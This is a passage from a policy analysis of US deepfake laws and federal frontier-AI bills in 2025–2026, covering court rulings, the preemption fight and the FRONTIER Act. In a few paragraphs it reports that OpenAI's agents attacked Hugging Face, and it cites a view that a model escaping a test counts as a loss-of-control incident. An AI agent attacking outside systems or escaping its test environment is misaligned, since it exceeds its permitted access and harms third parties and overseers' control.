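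California appealed in September 2025. The two sides filed their main arguments about AB 2655 in January and March 2026, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta*, a case history by lawyers for the challengers. The challengers want the appeals court to reject the law on First Amendment grounds as well, so that it would fail even if Section 230 did not apply.

AB 2655 gave platforms 72 hours to act, while the TAKE IT DOWN Act gives them only 48. The stricter deadline is still in force partly because Congress, unlike a state, can make exceptions to earlier federal laws such as Section 230. The TAKE IT DOWN Act doesn't mention Section 230, so a platform could still try to use Section 230 as a defence. But a state that copied the federal removal duty would probably face a stronger challenge than the federal government does.

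### Minnesota's two laws

Minnesota's law making it a crime to share election deepfakes has so far stayed in force. Kohls and Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator, asked for an injunction against it, but a lower court refused. The Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit upheld that refusal in February 2026, according to MLex's *Minn. legislator, content creator fail to win deepfake law injunction appeal* (2026).

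X, Elon Musk's social network, brought its own case. The trial court paused X's constitutional claims until the other appeal ended but let it argue that Section 230 overrode the law, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). Judge Laura Provinzino later rejected that argument because X lacked standing, meaning it had not shown that the law threatened it. The law applies to people who share a deepfake to injure a candidate or influence an election. X had offered no evidence that it ever did so, and its lawyer "admitted as much at oral argument", according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*.

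Narrow coverage therefore helped protect Minnesota's law in court. Because the law covered people who meant to mislead voters and not the platforms they used, a rich company found it hard to challenge. California's AB 2655 covered platforms directly, which made it easy for X to challenge. But neither Minnesota ruling decided whether the law violates the First Amendment, and a challenger who really wants to share such videos could still win on that point.

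In May 2026 Minnesota went further with sexual images and banned "nudification", the use of AI to make nude pictures of real people. The law covers companies that provide the tools. Legislators voted 197 to 1 in favour, according to *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). xAI sued on July 27, five days before the law took effect.

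Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend Minnesota's ban on nudification apps, first in July and again after fuller argument. He noted that xAI had waited 81 days after the law's enactment to act, and that a company that truly feared irreparable harm would have acted sooner. Minnesota can therefore fine companies while the case continues (MPR News, *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection*, 2026). The delay has little bearing on whether the law is constitutional. Masnick (2026), who writes about technology law at Techdirt, thinks people should shun nudification apps but calls the ban "ridiculously overbroad" and expects it to fail. A speaker on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) thought Minnesota had a stronger case than California, because intimate images have less protection than political speech.

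Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, fought xAI, whereas Colorado's had agreed to hold off enforcement. Colorado's attorney general had less reason to fight because the state was about to replace its law. Still, a state official probably finds it easier to defend a law that nearly every legislator supported, and a law against fake nudes is more popular than one about impact assessments.

### Whether the same approach would work for AI developers

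| Measure | Main target | Progress | Court rulings |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | People who publish sexual images, and platforms | Law after about a year (House vote 409–2) | None known |
| DEFIANCE Act | People who make or share sexual deepfakes | Passed the Senate twice, no House vote in almost three years | Not law |
| NO FAKES Act | Anyone who copies a voice or likeness, and platforms | Approved by a Senate committee in June 2026 | Not law |
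| California AB 2839 | People who share election deepfakes | Law in 2024 | Struck down |
| California AB 2655 | Platforms | Law in 2024 | Struck down, on appeal |
| Minnesota election law | People who share election deepfakes to affect a vote | Law | Still in force, constitutionality undecided |
| Minnesota nudification ban | Providers of AI tools | Law in 2026 (197–1) | In force while the case continues |

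One of the three bills was enacted, a far higher rate than the 2.5 percent for AI bills in Congress. But these three are among the best-known bills, so the table is more useful for comparing them with one another.

Judges decide whether a law fits the Constitution and federal statutes, and a large majority in the legislature does not help it survive in court. What the law covers and whom it regulates matter more. The two laws that Mendez struck down dealt with political speech, and one of them also made platforms responsible for what their users posted.

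These grounds apply less clearly to safety rules for AI developers. Section 230 protects companies from liability for what other people post, while a duty to test a model or report its failures concerns the developer's own conduct. A developer could still argue that a published safety report is compelled speech, but that case would not involve a voter's right to mock a candidate. The defeats in California are therefore poor evidence that courts would reject laws like SB 53.

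The easy votes for deepfake laws are an even poorer guide to the prospects of bills that regulate AI developers. Most deepfake laws impose duties on individuals or on the platforms that host their posts. A company whose model made a fake nude has almost no duties under the TAKE IT DOWN Act unless it also publishes the image. Large technology companies could endorse the Act without changing how they build AI, an option that SB 1047 did not give the frontier developers that opposed it.

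Minnesota's nudification ban is the best evidence on the other side, because it does put duties on AI companies and it passed almost unanimously. Like the EU's ban, it covers a single output that few companies earn much from. A bill that banned one equally indefensible use of a frontier model, such as helping to design a nerve agent, might attract similar support. A duty to hire auditors or delay a release, by contrast, costs a developer money on every model, including those that never harm anyone.

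Musk's companies show that a supporter of one deepfake law can oppose another with a different target. X endorsed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires platforms to act after a complaint, but sued over AB 2655. xAI sued over the nudification ban, which requires a company to prevent the images in the first place. This record could also reflect a stronger objection to state laws than to federal ones, or an objection to rules on political speech. Even so, a sponsor should ask the allies of a deepfake bill whether they would support duties on developers before counting on them.

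## Congress: one large AI bill, its smaller successor and the fight over state laws

Many AI companies would rather follow one federal law than a different law in each state. In 2025 their allies in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing AI laws, with no federal rules to replace them, and the Senate rejected this 99 to 1. Later proposals would override some state laws and set federal safety rules in exchange, but none has become law.

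### How a broad coalition blocked the freeze

The freeze, a clause in President Trump's 2025 budget bill, would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. Few people noticed the clause until the House had passed the bill. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a far-right Republican, said she hadn't known about it and would have voted against the bill if she had, according to Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*.

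The opponents who then came forward had little else in common. They included the left-wing senators Bernie Sanders and Ed Markey, union leaders, religious conservatives and the populist broadcaster Steve Bannon. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and 16 other Republican governors wrote that they supported Trump's vision of "American AI dominance" but opposed losing their power to protect their citizens. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, objected that the freeze would undo child-protection measures her state had just passed.

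These people all wanted states to keep their powers, though for different purposes. The freeze offered them nothing in return, so no group had a reason to break away and bargain.

Senator Ted Cruz, who supported the freeze, negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, that would have shortened the freeze to five years and exempted some laws. The compromise collapsed after Bannon and others protested to Blackburn's office, and she joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in an amendment to remove the freeze. The Senate approved the amendment in July 2025.

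The 99 votes to remove the clause overstate the opposition to it. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Woolf that everyone had realised by then that "the votes weren't there", and even Cruz voted for removal. Like late co-sponsors, many of the 99 senators were joining a side that had already won.

Blocking the freeze also took fewer votes than passing a law would. Republicans held 53 of the Senate's 100 seats, and a simple majority could amend the budget bill, so four Republicans were enough if every Democrat joined them. Most other bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, a tactic for delaying a vote, so a safety bill supported by every Democrat would have needed thirteen Republicans.

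### The proposed trade and the December order

In the autumn of 2025 Dean Ball, a policy writer who had worked on AI in the Trump White House, proposed that Congress write the requirements of California's SB 53 into federal law in exchange for preempting some state AI laws. Leicht, in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, supported the idea but thought safety groups needed more in return, such as light testing of models before release, because SB 53 was already law and did not seem to be in much danger.

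Leicht expected voters to worry mainly about jobs and children as AI entered their daily lives, which would give unions and child-safety groups influence at the expense of both safety specialists and accelerationists. He thought that if safety groups added a clause on frontier models to somebody else's popular bill, negotiators would cut that clause first, because the bill's main supporters wouldn't risk their own cause to save it. He wanted safety groups and accelerationists to make a deal while they still led the debate, trading narrow but strong safety rules for preemption that reached somewhat beyond frontier models.

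Safety groups had good reasons to hesitate over a deal. It would anger the allies who had helped defeat the freeze, and if it then failed in Congress, the groups would have lost those allies for nothing. Leicht suggested negotiating privately to reduce this risk. Some advocates also expected better terms after the 2026 elections. Leicht replied that a partisan bill was unlikely to pass the Senate whoever won, and that neither frightening incidents nor a mass movement would do enough for frontier rules.

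Republicans, meanwhile, kept looking for a way to preempt state laws without such a deal. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported a new attempt that November. On December 11 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that conflicted with his policy. Because a president can't cancel a state law by order, it directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and White House officials to recommend a preemption bill to Congress. Mitchell (2026), in *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*, describes the next major proposal as a response to the instruction to recommend a bill.

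### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined them. They published the draft for comment, and nobody has formally introduced it.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office lists 46 sections, 22 of them on education and work. These include AI scholarships, centres at community colleges, employment forecasts, and a requirement that employers state in mass-layoff notices whether AI was a substantial factor. Other sections would raise fines for fraud, set up research prizes, require a study of government pressure on AI companies over content, and renew a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks.

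Only a few sections put duties on frontier developers. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish and follow a safety framework, much as in California. They would also have to hire a government-licensed auditor within a year of enactment and every six months after that. The auditor would judge whether the company had kept its promises and also whether its precautions were adequate, which goes further than the audits in Illinois.

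In return, the draft would displace state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. States could still regulate how people use AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the line between the two is hard to draw. A state law requiring chatbots to refuse sexual conversations with children, for example, regulates a product, but a company may have to retrain its model to comply.

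The preemption would end after three years, as would the transparency and audit duties, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Even if the first audit came exactly a year after enactment, a developer would face only four or five before the requirement ended.

### Who opposed the draft

Most critics of the draft attacked its preemption clause. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption a "generational mistake", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said it didn't justify preempting the states. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Texan, called preemption a "non-starter". Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for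 Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

A group of 203 state legislators asked Congress on June 16 to remove the clause, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Democrats outnumbered Republicans in the group by only 104 to 98. People from both parties had again united to defend state powers against a federal bill.

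Rep. Lori Trahan's office answered in its *AI Framework FAQ* (2026) that state attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules, giving the country "a single standard backed by multiple enforcers". But the federal government could halt a state's lawsuit by filing its own, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

A few critics objected to the safety duties. NetChoice, the technology trade association, said the audits could expose trade secrets. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen worried instead that the rules would be "just words on paper" without federal staff to enforce them.

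The draft's sections on work did not win over the unions that spoke publicly. The leaders of the American Federation of Teachers and a flight attendants' union gave the draft a "hard no" and called it a giveaway to the AI industry. This looks like a failed logroll, though the sponsors may not have meant those sections as an offer to labour. Most of the sections provided for studies, data and training, which are worth little to a union that expects to lose state protections.

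Adding subjects also had a drawback. Roll Call reports that political objections to the federal cybersecurity agency had already held up a long renewal of the 2015 law, so including that law brought an unrelated dispute into the AI bill.

### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later the same six members introduced the frontier part as a separate nine-section bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) shows that they dropped the material on work, education and research but made the safety rules stricter in several ways.

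| | Great American AI Act, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main subjects | Frontier models, work, education, cybersecurity, research, fraud | Frontier models |
| Lightest duties | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million | All frontier developers |
| Safety framework | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in three years |
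| Outside checks | Audits every six months | Yearly audits, plus continuing assessment of the very largest developers |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Power to suspend a model | Only through a court | Commerce secretary, in an emergency |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None |
| State laws displaced | Those specifically on model development | Those on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports |
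| End of preemption | After three years | None |

Compared with the draft, the FRONTIER Act adds duties for some companies and reduces them for others. A company with no revenue that trained a frontier model would have had no duties under the draft, but under the FRONTIER Act it must publish basic facts about the model and report incidents. A company with $600 million in revenue that had spent only $400 million on AI over three years would have had the full duties under the draft, but has only the lightest ones under the new bill.

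The most important addition is the power to suspend a model. If the commerce secretary finds in writing that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the secretary can restrict its development, release or internal use. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary must make a new finding to renew it. The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the government must justify the order. Fines can reach $10 million per violation per day, so a developer that ignored an order for 30 days could owe $300 million for a single violation.

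Parshall (2026), in *Congress moves at tech pace*, thinks a developer would also have to report any model that escaped from a test, because the bill counts loss of control as an incident even if nobody is hurt. Parshall runs an AI policy institute and is not a lawyer, but if this reading is right, the bill would have covered the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, which California's law did not. Parshall also found gaps in the bill. The office receiving the reports would have no budget of its own and no power to demand documents, and only the auditors of the very largest developers, roughly five companies, would have to alert the secretary to an imminent danger.

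### Why the second bill won more support

Several advocates who had criticised the draft praised its successor. *What They're Saying*, from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode calling it "meaningfully better" and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calling it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Leicht thought it was worth pursuing. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, liked its focus on a handful of companies.

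Trahan's office called these supporters a "broad coalition". They differed in politics, but most worked for AI policy groups or think tanks, and the July list included no union or large AI developer. Some also had an interest in audits, such as Fathom, which promotes a market for independent verifiers.

The two bills had the same six sponsors, three from each party, so the mix of sponsors can't explain the warmer reception. But other things did change. OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack in the same week that the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act. Representative Erin Houchin, one of the Republicans, cited the attack as a reason to act, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Advocates had also spent seven weeks suggesting changes and may have been pleased that some were accepted.

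Public Knowledge, a consumer group, provides the best evidence about which change mattered. It opposed the June draft because the preemption clause was too broad, then endorsed the FRONTIER Act as "the best proposal (so far)". The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *ICYMI* says the narrower clause answered the group's central concern. Trahan had an interest in saying so, but the group had objected to preemption from the start. Between the two bills, the safety duties became stricter and the group's support grew.

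ARI remained unconvinced, again largely because of preemption. Carson objected in ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that state laws would lose force immediately, while the market for federal auditors would take years to develop. If Trump had signed the bill on January 1, 2027, the day New York's frontier law takes effect, New York could have lost its law that day, but the Commerce Department would have had until the end of June just to write its first rules.

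The new clause displaces fewer state laws than the draft would have, but it has no end date. Parshall adds that nothing ties the preemption to the federal duties, so if a court struck down the transparency rules as compelled speech and left the rest of the bill in force, states still couldn't fill the gap. Parshall thinks adding one sentence to the bill could fix this.

### Whether preemption is the real division

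The safety advocates who opposed these bills mostly wanted stronger duties, so preemption divided them far more than how strict the rules were. Obernolte presents a uniform national standard as one of the bill's main benefits, and some legislators may accept audits only because they come with it. Removing preemption could therefore lose those legislators' support, even if it gained ARI's.

| Proposal | State laws it would displace | Latest stage |
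|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, 2025 | Most laws restricting AI, for ten years | Senate removed the clause, 99–1 |
| Cruz–Blackburn compromise | The same with some exemptions, for five years | Abandoned |
| Great American AI Act | Laws on model development, for three years | Replaced in part by the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Laws on three frontier safety duties, permanently | Sent to two House committees |
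| FRONTIER Act, November revision | Would preserve stronger state laws | Summary published, full text to follow |
| SAFE AI Act | None that are stronger than the federal rules | Outline published in November |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | State AI laws, to an extent not yet settled | No text published by mid-September |

The SAFE AI Act will test whether Republicans will support federal safety rules that don't preempt state laws. Two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and one Republican, Celeste Maloy of Utah, published an outline on November 19, 2026. The bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, and would create emergency powers to stop dangerous models. Jacobs described it as "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could go further, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).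 Maloy welcomed the room it left for "Utah and other states". Republican governors made the same argument against the 2025 freeze, but as a case for a federal safety bill it has so far brought in only one Republican sponsor.

Trahan announced a revised FRONTIER Act on the same day, according to Targeted News Service. The revised bill preserves stronger state laws and so gives up much of the uniformity that Obernolte and others had sought. Its chances depend more on whether they accept this change than on another endorsement from a safety group.

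In the Senate, the sponsors are more powerful but the terms are less clear. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, has been negotiating with Cruz and Amy Klobuchar on a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of unsafe models and override state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which draws on Reuters' reporting. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Cruz tried to freeze state laws in 2025 without offering any federal safety rules, but the bill he has been negotiating would combine such rules with an override of state laws.

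That shift weakens Leicht's case for settling early. Safety advocates who refused to make a deal in 2025 later received an offer with stricter duties and narrower preemption than Ball had proposed, though a dramatic incident probably helped. But Congress has yet to pass a law, and Leicht had warned that it might never do so.

### Progress by December 2026

The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on July 23. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action by early September. On September 16, Trahan, Obernolte and eight other House members urged House leaders to act, noting that committees had already approved "dozens of bipartisan bills" on AI, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). Those bills were waiting for the leaders to schedule a vote.

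The Senate had a similar delay. Before the August recess, Cruz cancelled a committee meeting that was to amend AI legislation, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. That fits Leicht's warning that more popular subjects would push frontier rules aside. In October Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, published her own framework for catastrophic risks, as Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported.

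Any bill that hasn't passed will have to start again in January 2027, when Democratic majorities take over. Axios predicted in June that if Democrats won the House, they would probably prefer their own party's framework to Trahan's bipartisan deal. They could schedule votes that Republican leaders had not, and they might be less willing to preempt state laws. But a Senate minority can still filibuster, and Trump can veto what passes, so a Democratic safety bill will need Republican support, which may bring preemption back into the negotiations.

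### Campaign money

Woolf reports that in August 2025 donors including Meta, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Perplexity AI and OpenAI's Greg Brockman pledged $200 million to two new super PACs. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. One of the two, Leading the Future, started with $100 million in pledges.

Leicht expected such money to work mainly as a threat. The committee's staff could call a congressional office, mention their budget, and list the safety groups they hoped the member would avoid. Few voters cared about frontier safety, so many members would see no reason to risk working with those groups. Unions and child-safety groups were better protected because voters cared about their causes. Leicht feared they might start leaving safety groups out of meetings to avoid attracting the committee's attention.

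The clearest election result was a loss for the safety side. Alex Bores lost in New York despite heavy spending in his support. This one defeat can't show that opposing AI regulation wins elections, or that a broader coalition would have saved Bores. Voters choose candidates for many reasons, and the winner of a Democratic primary may also favour AI rules.

Some members of Congress have publicly supported safety rules despite the threat. Three Republicans signed the September letter, and three sponsored the FRONTIER Act. But signing a letter is much less risky politically than forcing a vote, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the threat has influenced the leaders who control the timetable.

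Safety groups have also spent money to pressure people who share many of their aims. Days before Trahan released the June draft, ARI began advertising in Massachusetts to urge her "to oppose a ban on state AI legislation". Trahan was writing audit requirements that ARI broadly wanted, but they disagreed about how much of their power to regulate AI the states should give up in exchange.
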